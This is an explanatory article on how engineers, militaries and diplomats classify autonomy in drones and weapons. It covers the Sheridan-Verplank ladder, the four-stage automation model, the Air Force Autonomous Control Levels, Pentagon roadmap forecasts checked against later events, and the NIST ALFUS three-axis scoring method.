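# Levels and dimensions of autonomy in unmanned and weapon systems

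## What autonomy means in a vehicle and in a weapon

Unmanned vehicles and modern weapons differ widely in how much they do without a person directing them. Some drones need a pilot on the ground for the whole flight, while some naval guns can detect an incoming missile, aim and fire without anyone pulling a trigger. Since the 1970s engineers, and later militaries and diplomats, have built classification schemes to describe these differences. Some schemes place a system on a single scale of *levels of autonomy*, with full human control at the bottom. Others rate it on several *dimensions*, which are properties that can vary independently, such as the human's role or the machine's complexity. A weapon's category can determine who must approve it, how lawyers assess it and what testers have to show. All the schemes rely on a few terms that people use loosely, "autonomy" most of all.

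### Delegated execution

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a given function, once activated, without a human directing it. A function is any separable task that designers can assign to either a person or the machine, such as holding a course or telling a truck from a tank.

Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes autonomy as depending on three linked capabilities: sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors collect data, and software interprets it, often by comparing it with patterns in memory. A control system turns the result into a course of action, which motors, wings or a warhead carry out. The deciding step ranges from very crude to elaborate. A landmine has a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values, while a long-range air-to-air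 missile may work out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. In both cases people set the goal beforehand.

Philosophers use "autonomy" in a much stronger sense. In the tradition that runs from Kant, an autonomous person acts on principles of their own choosing and can therefore be blamed for the result. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish "making choices" from "executing processes" and hold that machines have so far done only the latter. Boulanin makes the same point from an engineering perspective, saying that a control system does what its programmers wrote, however complicated the program. Some scholars would stop using the word for machines altogether because they think it implies qualities no technology can have.

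Most engineers have kept the word "autonomy" but tried to narrow its meaning. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from a committee that advises the Pentagon, defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. The committee worried that the word made journalists and some commanders think of computers taking uncontrolled action, which was holding back the use of functions that worked. Williams and Scharre, in the 2015 NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, see little gain in discussing free will, since people still dispute whether humans have it. That seems right for classifying a weapon, but the philosophical sense of autonomy does matter for blame. If a machine only executes processes, responsibility for the outcome has to rest with people, and it can be hard to say which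 people.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Many engineers would like to reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated machines and use other words for simpler ones. Williams and Scharre illustrate the three usual categories with thermostats. An old mechanical thermostat is *automatic* because, like a toaster or a tripwire, it has one simple physical response to its surroundings. A programmable thermostat is *automated* because it follows a more complex set of rules. A thermostat that learns the household's habits and adjusts itself is *autonomous*, at least to those who reserve the word for self-direction, learning or behavior that nobody could predict by inspecting the code.

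A 2012 version of British military doctrine defines an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system, under the same doctrine, understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among alternative courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. Williams and Scharre base a rough test on the same idea. Given identical inputs and conditions, an automatic system always produces the same output, while an autonomous one may not.

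This test sorts real machines badly. Boulanin describes a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that it does not get stuck repeating itself. It gives different outputs for the same input and would pass as autonomous, although it is a very simple machine. A missile that compares several routes before picking one would fail if its software contains no random step, because it would pick the same route every time it received the same input. Williams and Scharre admit that if engineers know the probability of every possible output, even a variable process starts to look like a very complicated automatic one. They answer that a truly self-governing system would have to use algorithms that learn and adapt. This requirement keeps automatic and autonomous systems distinct, but it excludes nearly every weapon that people argue about. *Autonomy, artificial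 intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that existing weapons which select and attack targets by themselves generally run on simple, rule-based software.

Predictability is also hard to test. The ICRC distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what outcome it will produce. An engineer can know everything about how a mine works and still not know who will step on it, or when, because the outcome depends as much on the surroundings as on the mechanism.

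The ICRC treats "automated" and "autonomous" as interchangeable in its legal analysis because it found no clear technical distinction between them and no general agreement on what they mean. Lundgren and Wood quote this finding with approval and prefer a sliding scale. Other experts still see value in a firm line, and they have a point about at least one kind of machine, since a weapon that can rewrite its own rules after testing differs in an important way from one that cannot. But it is clearer to record "learns in the field" as a separate property than to include it in the meaning of "autonomous".

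The dispute is also partly political. Boulanin reports that at the expert meetings in Geneva between 2014 and 2016, some states defined autonomy broadly enough to cover weapons already in service, while others defined it so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. A government that uses a narrow enough definition can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons. Under the definition at the start of this section, all three thermostats are autonomous in holding a temperature, but they differ in complexity.

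### Autonomy belongs to functions

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with its control station, data links and operators. Williams and Scharre describe the Predator, an American drone, as an unmanned platform but a manned system, because the aircraft flies empty but a large ground crew supports it. Being unmanned is also different from being autonomous. They note that in 2015 a hobbyist could buy a drone for under $1,000 that took off, landed and followed a moving object by itself, which was more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper had, a military aircraft that pilots fly remotely. Aircraft with a pilot aboard can have autonomous functions too. Some fighters carry a system that takes the controls if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground, and it first prevented a crash over Syria in early 2015.

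So it makes little sense to call a whole vehicle autonomous without saying what it does autonomously. A self-driving car chooses its lane and speed, but the passenger chooses the destination. Boulanin sorts the functions of military systems into five areas:

- *Mobility* covers navigation, take-off and landing, collision avoidance and returning to base when the data link fails.
- *Health management* covers detecting faults, managing power and, in principle, self-repair.
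- *Interoperability* is the ability to work with other machines or with people, as in a swarm.
- *Battlefield intelligence* means collecting and analyzing data of military value.
- *Use of force* runs from detecting and identifying a target, through tracking and selecting it, to controlling the fire.

Designers can delegate some of these functions to a vehicle while leaving others to people. A drone might navigate on its own and monitor its engine while a person studies its camera feed and controls its missiles. The Defense Science Board makes the same point about functions in general, and adds that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, if only through the limits designers write into its software.

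The two most important functions in a weapon are selecting a target and applying force to it, known as the *critical functions*. According to the ICRC, selecting a target includes searching for or detecting it, identifying it, tracking it and choosing it. Attacking means using force against the target, which includes neutralizing, damaging or destroying it. Boulanin uses "critical functions" more broadly to include battlefield intelligence, but most definitions of autonomous weapons now use the narrower sense.

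A weapon can be autonomous in its critical functions but have little autonomy otherwise. A mine cannot navigate, repair itself or communicate with other machines, but it goes off without anyone directing it. Conversely, under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target someone has already defined.

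### One munition through the targeting cycle

Militaries divide an attack into a *targeting cycle* of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood recommend stating which steps a machine performs by itself, because autonomy can raise quite different problems at different steps. Letting software follow a vehicle that a soldier has already identified is much less fraught than letting it pick out the vehicle.

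A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, is a good example. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Israeli Harpy, which its maker has sold to Turkey, South Korea, China and India, targets air-defense radars. Williams and Scharre describe it as searching a wide area and flying into the first radar that meets its target parameters. These parameters are a pattern of radio emissions that people have loaded into its memory beforehand. The table follows one flight.

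| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | People choose the search area and the signatures to look for, and launch the munition | Human |
| Find | Sensors pick up a radar transmitting in the area | Machine |
| Fix | The munition works out where the signal comes from | Machine |
| Track | It keeps hold of the signal as it flies | Machine |
| Target | Software matches the signal to a stored signature, and the match settles that this radar is the one to strike | Machine, using criteria that humans set |
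| Engage | The munition dives into the radar | Machine |
| Assess | Someone finds out whether the strike worked | Human, by other means, since the munition no longer exists |

The "target" row is the contentious one. In a strike from a crewed aircraft, someone at this point usually has a particular object in view and judges whether to attack it. With the Harpy, people make their judgment before launch, when they approve a description of a target rather than a particular object. The ICRC points out that the user therefore does not know which specific target the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. A radio signature also carries no information about what is next to the antenna.

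If the same airframe carried a camera and a data link, and an operator picked the target on a screen before the dive, the munition would still fly and home in by itself. Only the "target" row would change, from the munition to the operator. That is enough to take the weapon out of the ICRC's definition, even though an observer on the ground might see no difference between the two versions. This is why the ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

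### In, on and out of the loop

The table shows who performs each step, but not whether anyone could have stopped the machine partway through. Writers on autonomy describe this with three phrases about a "loop" of control.

- A human is *in the loop* when the machine must wait for that person's approval before each action.
- A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts without waiting but the person can watch it and stop it.
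- A human is *out of the loop* when, after activating the system, the person can neither approve its actions nor stop them.

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a single function, so the same person may be in the loop for firing and on the loop for steering. They describe the formal arrangement, and a supervisor may not have the time or information to step in. They also don't indicate what is at stake. Williams and Scharre point out that a toaster and a mine both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them.

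The mine also shows that a machine with very little capability can have a great deal of authority, while more capable machines often have little. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, counted 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention. Another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise operators, who then decided whether to attack. Better recognition software would make those 50 more capable without giving them any more authority to fire. A weapon or vehicle's category of autonomy may therefore describe either how much people have handed over to the machine or how capable it is.

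## Ladders of levels, from the laboratory to the military roadmap

Engineers began numbering levels of autonomy decades before diplomats took up the subject, and different groups ranked different things. Researchers who studied console operators ranked how much of a decision a person hands over to the machine, while US Air Force engineers ranked what an aircraft can do. The scales look alike, with numbered levels and something close to full autonomy at the top, so people often quote a level without saying which scale it belongs to.

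### Sheridan and Verplank's ten degrees

The oldest of these scales comes from underwater robotics. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study for the US Office of Naval Research. An operator on a ship who controls a submersible's arm through a slow acoustic link can't correct every movement in time, so a computer on the vehicle has to do part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank devised the scale to describe how much of the job the computer does.

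They split a decision into small acts, such as listing the options, selecting one, approving it, carrying it out and reporting the result, and asked who performs each. Most later writers use a slightly reworded version from 2000, which runs as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
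4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

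The criterion for moving up the ladder changes along the way. Between rungs 2 and 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing, while the human still carries out the action. At rung 5 the computer also carries out the action, but only if the operator approves, whereas at rung 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. From rung 7 upward the human has no say before the action, and at rungs 8 and 9 only the reporting gets worse.

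A machine can move up each of these steps without becoming more intelligent. A cockpit warning that tells the pilot to pull up is at rung 4. The fighter system that takes the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground is at about 6 or 7, depending on whether the pilot has time to override it. Both could use the same terrain map and flight-path prediction. The second system is also connected to the flight controls and has permission to use them, although engineers would want much stronger evidence of reliability before giving that permission.

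Scoring works well for a single, clearly bounded decision but less well for a whole vehicle, which makes many decisions at once and may sit on a different rung for each. The scale also doesn't measure how long the operator has to veto an action at rung 6. A system that allows ten minutes to cancel a route change gets the same score as one that allows three seconds to cancel a missile launch.

### Four stages, each with its own level

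Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which also gave the ten rungs their familiar wording. They pointed out that the rungs mostly describe choosing and acting, whereas machines also help people well before there is a choice to make. They therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, from low to high.

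*Information acquisition* covers sensing and sorting data. At a low level, a machine might point a sensor where the operator wants it, and at a higher level it might highlight some of the incoming data or filter the rest out. *Information analysis* covers drawing inferences, such as projecting where another aircraft will be in two minutes. *Decision selection* is the stage the ten rungs fit best. *Action implementation* means carrying out the choice. Parasuraman and his colleagues give the example of a photocopier, which can leave sorting, collating and stapling to the user or do some or all of them itself.

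The result is a profile of four levels. Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone that flies at about 60,000 feet, shows why such a profile is useful. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a 25-year plan for American military drones, describes how the aircraft worked in its early years. The four-stage model would score it roughly as follows.

| Stage | How Global Hawk handled it | Level |
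|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The camera built up a large picture from many small frames | Fairly high |
| Analyzing it | The aircraft sent its data to the ground, where people interpreted it | Low |
| Deciding | People planned the mission, and software held preset responses to faults | Low for the mission, high for faults |
| Acting | The aircraft flew itself from take-off to landing | High |

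A single autonomy score for this aircraft would hide its low score in analysis, which mattered a great deal to the Air Force because interpreting data on the ground took people and bandwidth. In the same roadmap, Pentagon planners expected onboard processing power to eventually outpace the capacity of the radio links, so that drones could send down results instead of raw data. In the four-stage model, this would raise autonomy at the analysis stage, which could happen without changing who decides what to do with the results.

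Parasuraman and his colleagues meant the model as a design tool. They advised designers to choose a level for each stage by first considering how it would affect the operator's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it would lead to complacency or loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong outcome would be. They concluded that designers can often automate the information stages heavily, but should keep the decision stage at a lower level where mistakes are serious and the machine is imperfect. An operator who no longer works out the options is less likely to notice when conditions change, and is out of practice when the machine fails.

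The stages overlap. Suppose software marks one radar contact in red as hostile and leaves the others grey. A designer could call that analysis, because a person still chooses the target, but an operator with a few seconds to act will probably choose the red one. The designer could honestly report a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for decision, and the scores would leave out most of the software's influence on the choice.

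### The Autonomous Control Levels

Around 2000 the Pentagon was funding research on fixed-wing aircraft and wanted a way to measure progress in autonomy, so the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Autonomous Control Levels (ACLs). Bruce Clough, an engineer there, explained the reasoning behind them in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). He separated autonomy from intelligence and proposed judging a vehicle by what it could accomplish on a mission.

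Two versions of the scale circulated. The drone roadmaps used ten short labels, which also appear in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). Clough's own chart adds a level zero and uses different names. By 2005 the directors of the Army, Navy and Air Force research laboratories had all adopted the scale.

| Level | Roadmaps of 2002 and 2005 | Clough's chart |
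|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Remotely piloted vehicle |
| 1 | Remotely guided | Executes a preplanned mission |
| 2 | Real-time health diagnosis | Changeable mission |
| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions | Robust response to real-time faults and events |
| 4 | Replans its route on board | Vehicle that adapts to faults and events |
| 5 | Group coordination | Real-time coordination of several vehicles |
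| 6 | Group tactical replanning | Real-time cooperation of several vehicles |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | Battlespace knowledge |
| 8 | Distributed control | Battlespace cognizance |
| 9 | Group strategic goals | Battlespace swarm cognizance |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | Fully autonomous |

Clough gave each level four entries, one for each step in the observe-orient-decide-act loop. In this model of combat decisions, developed by Air Force colonel John Boyd, a pilot takes in the situation, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then starts again. A vehicle at level 1 in Clough's chart observes little beyond its own attitude and position, orients itself by checking its equipment before and after the flight, decides by following a preloaded plan, and acts with miles of empty airspace around it. At level 4 it receives data from friendly forces, compensates for most failures, recalculates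 its path in response to events, and can fly within hundreds of yards of other aircraft. At level 10 it has information about everything in the battlespace and needs little guidance.

The four columns resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to score separately, but Clough wanted a single overall number. An aircraft with level 5 sensors and level 2 planning software therefore has no obvious place on his chart.

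The two roadmaps describe the work it took to reach the lower levels. Condor, an experimental long-endurance drone that first flew in 1988, followed a program from take-off to landing. Beyond that program, it could only switch between backup subsystems and use alternate runways on its own. Global Hawk went much further in handling faults. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, engineers drew up a table of everything that could fail, including data links, navigation equipment and flight computers, and every phase of flight in which it could fail. Each cell needed its own corrective action, because losing a computer during the take-off run requires a different response than losing one on the way to the target area. Programmers coded these actions as decision trees. The work was so laborious that contingency software was often among the last parts of a drone to be finished.

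All of this put Global Hawk at "Level 2-3" in 2002. In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense rated it "almost to Level 3". The 2005 chart groups Global Hawk with Shadow, a small Army drone, and Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, and places the Predator lower, at roughly Level 2.

Above level 4, every label in the roadmaps describes a group of aircraft rather than a single one. Two Pentagon research programs were meant to reach these levels. The unmanned combat aircraft of the Air Force and Navy, whose programs the Pentagon later merged as J-UCAS, were to demonstrate at least level 6. They would share target data and images over links between aircraft, divide up weapons and revise their plans together. Synchronization was difficult because each aircraft had to receive every message, interpret it the same way and produce the same plan as the others. An armed unmanned helicopter called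 UCAR was meant to reach levels 8 to 9. Its software would break a general mission objective into specific ones and feed them to a planner, and the helicopters would search for and attack targets together.

A lone aircraft can't score above 4 under the roadmap labels, however capable it is. In 2023 an American test jet, the X-62A, flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16 with machine-learning software at the controls and safety pilots aboard. Dogfighting is much harder than replanning a route, yet no level describes it. A flock of cheap drones that keep formation by simple rules could qualify for level 5.

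### The four levels of the 2011 roadmap

The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) covered ground vehicles and ships as well as aircraft, and a scale built around flight controls and swarms no longer suited it. It has four levels:

1. *Human operated.* A person makes all the decisions. The system may report what it senses but has no control of its own over its surroundings.
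2. *Human delegated.* The vehicle performs certain functions by itself once a person switches them on, such as an automatic engine control. The person and the automation don't operate the same function at the same time.
3. *Human supervised.* The system carries out a wide range of activities under general direction from a person. Either of them can start an action in response to what the sensors detect, but the system only within its current task.
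4. *Fully autonomous.* People give the system goals, and it turns them into tasks and performs them without interaction. A person can still step in during an emergency or change the goals, possibly after a long delay.

A system moves up this scale mainly as the operator steps back, first from single functions, then from the activity as a whole, and finally from everything except the goals. The idea is close to Sheridan and Verplank's, with fewer levels and without the detail about vetoes and reports. Level 4, the highest, also requires a machine that can plan, because it must turn a goal into tasks. A very simple machine that people merely leave alone therefore doesn't quite fit level 4. A landmine, which has no supervisor and cannot plan, fits none of the four definitions.

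The 2011 roadmap also differs from Sheridan and Verplank's scale in allowing a person to intervene at the top level. Someone can still monitor and recall a system that the Pentagon calls "fully autonomous", whereas at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 the computer ignores the human altogether.

### The same aircraft on two kinds of scale

The 2011 levels can be compared with the ACLs. The Pentagon stated the ACL figures for Global Hawk and J-UCAS, and the Predator's figure comes from the Pentagon's chart. The other entries are estimates based on the definitions and on how the aircraft worked.

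| Aircraft | Handover: who flies it? (2011 levels, out of 4) | Capability (ACL, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Mostly human operated: 1, with some functions at 2 | About 2 |
| Condor | Human supervised: 3, with no stick or rudder on the ground | About 2 |
| Global Hawk | Human supervised: 3 | 2 to 3 |
| J-UCAS, as planned | Human supervised: 3 | At least 6 |

Predator and Condor are about equal in capability but differ greatly in handover, since a Predator crew flew the aircraft by remote control, while Condor's operators could not fly theirs by hand. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recognized this difference in 2005, when it named two basic approaches to unmanned flight, "autonomy" (such as Global Hawk) and "pilot-in-the-loop" (such as Predator). However, its numbered scale put Global Hawk and Predator about one level apart.

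Global Hawk and J-UCAS share a level of handover, since both would fly under supervision, but J-UCAS was meant to do things in a group that Global Hawk couldn't attempt. Its weapons would have widened the gap between the scales further. In 2002, Pentagon planners described a control crew for combat drones that included someone with authority to release weapons. An aircraft at ACL 6 could therefore work out which member of the group should attack which target and still be at rung 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for firing, because it would wait for approval.

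The radar-hunting Harpy has the opposite profile. No one approves or vetoes its individual strikes, so it belongs near the top of a handover scale for that decision. It would probably score 1 or 2 under the ACLs, because it needs none of the fault diagnosis, route replanning or teamwork that earn points there.

The scale's name varied. The chart is labeled "Autonomous Control Levels" in both roadmaps, but the caption under one printing of it reads "Autonomous Capability Levels". "Control" suggests that the scale measures who is in charge, while its levels describe abilities. Pentagon planners did see that an aircraft's abilities and its freedom to act could differ. They wrote in 2002 that the services would probably need "scalable levels" of autonomous operation to suit different rules of engagement, from peacekeeping to full-scale war. The same aircraft, with the same software, would have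 more freedom in some operations than in others, but its ACL would not change.

### The forecasts, seen from 2026

The roadmaps plotted the ACLs against time, from 1955 to 2025, with existing aircraft near the bottom and planned ones towards the upper right. Alongside these charts, the Pentagon published dates for the missions that unmanned aircraft would take over, but the status of those dates changed between editions. The printed version of the earlier plan, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002), opens with a memorandum of March 2003 that calls the document "directive in nature" and refers to its 49 goals. By August 2005, the deputy head of the Pentagon's drone planning office was telling reporters that the new edition was a technology roadmap and didn't direct anybody to do anything, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have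 an Unmanned Armada?* (2005). The magazine also printed the timetable, so each entry can be checked.

| Mission for unmanned aircraft | Forecast in 2005 | What happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication relay | 2005-10 | Global Hawks with relay equipment flew over Afghanistan from about 2010 |
| Suppressing air defenses, in place of the EA-6B | 2005-10 | The Navy replaced the EA-6B with another crewed jet, the EA-18G |
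| Signals intelligence | 2010-15 | Global Hawk took on this work |
| Maritime patrol | 2010-15 | The Navy declared the Triton, a relative of Global Hawk, operational in 2023 |
| Penetrating strike | 2010-15 | No US service has acknowledged fielding such an aircraft |
| Aerial refueling | 2015-20 | A prototype of the Navy's MQ-25 first refueled a fighter in a test in 2021 |
| Battle management, in place of AWACS and Joint STARS | 2020-25 | Joint STARS retired without a direct unmanned replacement, and AWACS still flies with a crew |
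| Air combat, in place of the F-15 and F-16 | 2020-25 | Both fighters remain in service, and unmanned wingmen began flight tests in 2025 |
| Airlift, in place of the C-5, C-17 and C-130 | 2025-30 | Crews still fly all three |

The successes are all jobs in which a drone carries equipment on long, steady orbits. A planner could have foreseen most of them from what Global Hawk already did. The failures are missions that called for quick decisions near an enemy, and the 2005 roadmap had linked progress in weapon delivery to higher levels of autonomy for that reason.

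The longer-range forecasts of 2002 were no more accurate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that by 2012 the military would probably be operating drones the size of an F-16 that could suppress air defenses, jam radars and possibly strike deep targets. It also expected unmanned helicopters with 18 to 24 hours of endurance to be in demonstration and limited production. The experimental A160 helicopter stayed up for more than 18 hours in 2008, but the services never adopted it. For 2027, the planners imagined aircraft that change shape in flight and a pilot in a suit wired to the nerves and muscles. As of 2026, neither looks close to military service.

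Later plans were ambitious in the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) describes an Air Force plan extending to 2047. The Air Force meant to field a successor to the Reaper by 2020, with electronic warfare equipment and greater autonomy. It also expected drones of that size to evacuate casualties and rescue downed crews within a decade. The Air Force was still flying the Reaper in 2026. The plan's prediction that drones would fly as wingmen for crewed fighters has held up better, although such aircraft did not appear until the mid-2020s.

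One reason for the misses is that the planners tied autonomy to processor speed. In the 2005 roadmap, they estimated the human brain's capacity at 100 trillion instructions per second and 100 million megabytes of memory. They expected processors to match its speed around 2015 and its memory closer to 2030, and a processor as fast as the brain to cost about $10,000 by 2030. They predicted that a combat drone would then download its equivalent of fighter-pilot school in seconds. The hardware forecast was reasonable. Graphics processors that cost a few thousand dollars now perform more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, a rough but fair comparison. The predicted missions didn't follow, which suggests that processor speed wasn't the main obstacle. The planners did acknowledge that the amount of software needed for "thinking" was an open question.

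Money and authority mattered more than the charts indicated. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior Air Force procurement officer, argued in 2005 that an aircraft big enough to hold a pilot should have one. He thought the savings from removing the cockpit would go into secure, unjammable control links, and called the result "a wash", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The magazine also listed officials' reluctance to let a machine release weapons among the barriers. Better processors wouldn't necessarily remove that reluctance.

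The two programs at the top of the chart ended early. The Army had abandoned UCAR by the time the 2005 roadmap came out, though one of the charts still shows its goal, and the Pentagon ended J-UCAS in 2006. The X-47B, a Navy descendant of J-UCAS, landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in the air in 2015. These demonstrations involved single aircraft and did not include the teamwork that level 6 called for. The Navy retired the X-47B without turning it into a combat drone.

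Forecasts of quantity, by contrast, were too low. In 2002 the Pentagon had just over 90 drones in the field and planned to have about four times as many by 2010. In 2008 alone it bought 775, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. More than 700 of these were Ravens, small hand-launched aircraft that can follow a programmed route while the operator watches the camera. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2002 count may have left out the smallest drones. Still, the growth came largely from drones that were useful despite ranking low on the capability ladder.

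### Numbered levels in 2025 and 2026

No numbered scale has become standard for military drones. The ACLs now appear mainly in the research literature, and the Pentagon used the four levels of 2011 in its planning only briefly. In 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to stop using levels, and other American researchers had already switched to rating systems on three axes. The Pentagon's roadmap for 2017 to 2042 describes autonomy as a range from remote control to nearly full autonomy, without dividing it into levels. US policy on autonomous weapons uses named categories, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

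The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, unmanned jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, are the closest thing now flying to the old J-UCAS idea. The first two designs flew in August and October 2025. The program's numbers refer to batches of aircraft rather than levels of autonomy, so "Increment 1" is the first group that the Air Force intends to buy. For the software, officials separate flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft in the air and on course, from mission autonomy, which handles tactics, and different companies can supply each. This division by function is closer to the four-stage model than to a ladder, and it is easier to write into a contract than "level 6".

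A 2004 study by NATO's industrial advisory group listed four levels: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. The third and fourth levels differ in how the software gets its rules, not in who approves an attack. NATO drone crews are more likely to encounter the five "levels of interoperability" in STANAG 4586, the alliance's standard for drone control systems. These range from receiving a drone's data indirectly to full control of the aircraft, including launch and recovery. They describe what a control station can do with someone else's drone, so a station may have level 5 control over an aircraft with hardly any autonomy.

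Numbered handover scales have lasted better at sea. The British industry's code of practice for uncrewed vessels grades control from 0 to 5: crewed, operated, directed, delegated, monitored and autonomous. European defense officials developed the underlying scheme for naval drones. A scale based on the operator's involvement may be practical at sea because ships move slowly enough for a person ashore to take part in many decisions.

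Engineers in China have studied and adapted the American ACLs since at least 2011, when Chen Zongji and colleagues at Beihang University published a paper on control levels for drones. China's national standard for automated cars also uses six numbered levels, close to those the engineering body SAE International introduced in 2014. In talks on weapons, Chinese diplomats have preferred to list characteristics, such as whether anyone can stop the machine once it starts. It isn't clear from public documents whether the Chinese military grades its own drones by number.

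The new ladder that comes most directly from the battlefield is the five-level development plan of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for small attack drones. At the first level, terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the screen, and the module steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Later levels add the ability to find targets, then to navigate, and finally to take off and land. The levels follow the order in which the company expects to automate each function, so target detection comes before navigation, the reverse of how Global Hawk's engineers worked. A drone that has reached the third level can choose the target itself if the operator allows it.

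## The ALFUS method of scoring on three axes

By 2003 several American agencies had drawn up their own autonomy scales. The Air Force laboratory had its Autonomous Control Levels, and *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2004) listed similar efforts elsewhere in the Pentagon and at NASA, which wanted levels for a crewed spacecraft. In July 2003 people from more than 20 government organizations met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, to work out a common method, which they called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. The first volume only defined terms. After 17 workshops, Volume II of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presented the scoring method.

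The working group objected to scales that rank systems only by how much humans are involved. A washing machine would score well on such a scale because it completes its cycle without human help, yet few engineers would call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore also scores the difficulty of the mission and the environment. Huang and colleagues call the combination a system's *contextual autonomous capability*, which consists of the missions the system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independent of people it can be while doing so.

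In the 2004 terminology, "level of autonomy" depended on all three factors, but by 2007 the group used the phrase for independence from humans alone. "Level 6" can therefore mean different things in different ALFUS documents.

The group wrote ALFUS for vehicles more than for weapons. Its definition of an unmanned system includes "unattended munitions" but leaves out missiles, rockets and artillery. The definition could include or exclude a loitering munition such as the Harpy.

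### The axes and their metrics

Each axis has its own set of metrics. The main ones in Volume II are these:

| Axis | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and of levels they break down into; functions and vehicles involved; knowledge and precision required; number of decisions and how they affect each other; collaboration and data sharing; planning during the mission; weighing of costs and risks; awareness of the situation |
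| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that would work; how fast and how predictably the surroundings change; how well the system can recognize what matters in them |
| Human independence | Share of mission time in which an operator intervenes; share of the plan that people prepare; level at which people give instructions; who starts communication; operator workload |

Human independence has the most usable metrics. A tester can time an operator's interventions with a stopwatch and express them as a percentage of mission time. Another metric ranks the level of instruction the operator gives. At the lowest level the operator commands individual motors, followed by the autopilot, the route, mission tasks, tactical goals and strategic goals. At the highest level the operator only assigns the mission. The group also considered using Sheridan and Verplank's ten rungs as a metric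 on this axis, but had not decided by 2007.

For environmental complexity, Huang and colleagues proposed a "solution ratio":

complexity = number of possible choices / number of choices that work

A robot surrounded by miles of flat, harmless fields can go in any direction, so its ratio is 1. If only one move in 20 works, the ratio is 20, and if no move works, it is infinite. For a robot that can't move, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

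The ratio does not account for the difficulty of tight passages. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, because each gives a robot only one way forward and that way is correct. The group therefore added a rating for how tight the passage is. It runs from "unrestrictive" open space to "highly restrictive" passages, such as a bridge only 5 percent wider than the vehicle, and then to gaps the vehicle cannot fit through.

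Volume II doesn't specify the size of the area in which to count moves, or how to convert the ratio into a score. Its summary table also inverts the ratio, so that the most difficult environments have the lowest ratio of solutions to possibilities. Someone who took a figure from one part of the document and looked it up in the other would read the scale backwards.

### From subtasks to a level

A user scores a system in five steps:

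1. Choose the metrics that apply and give each a weight.
2. Split the mission into subtasks, and split those again until they are small enough to score. In the example in Volume II, a route reconnaissance includes a task called "tactically follow", which in turn includes "move to standoff position".
3. Score each of the smallest subtasks on every metric, for example from 0 to 10.
4. Combine the metric scores into one score per subtask, and then combine the subtask scores upward until the whole mission has a score on each axis.
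5. Compare the three axis scores with a summary table to get a level from 0 to 10 on each.

Huang and colleagues describe the combination in step 4 as a weighted average and illustrate it with a spreadsheet. "Move to standoff position" scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The spreadsheet gives the subtask

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8
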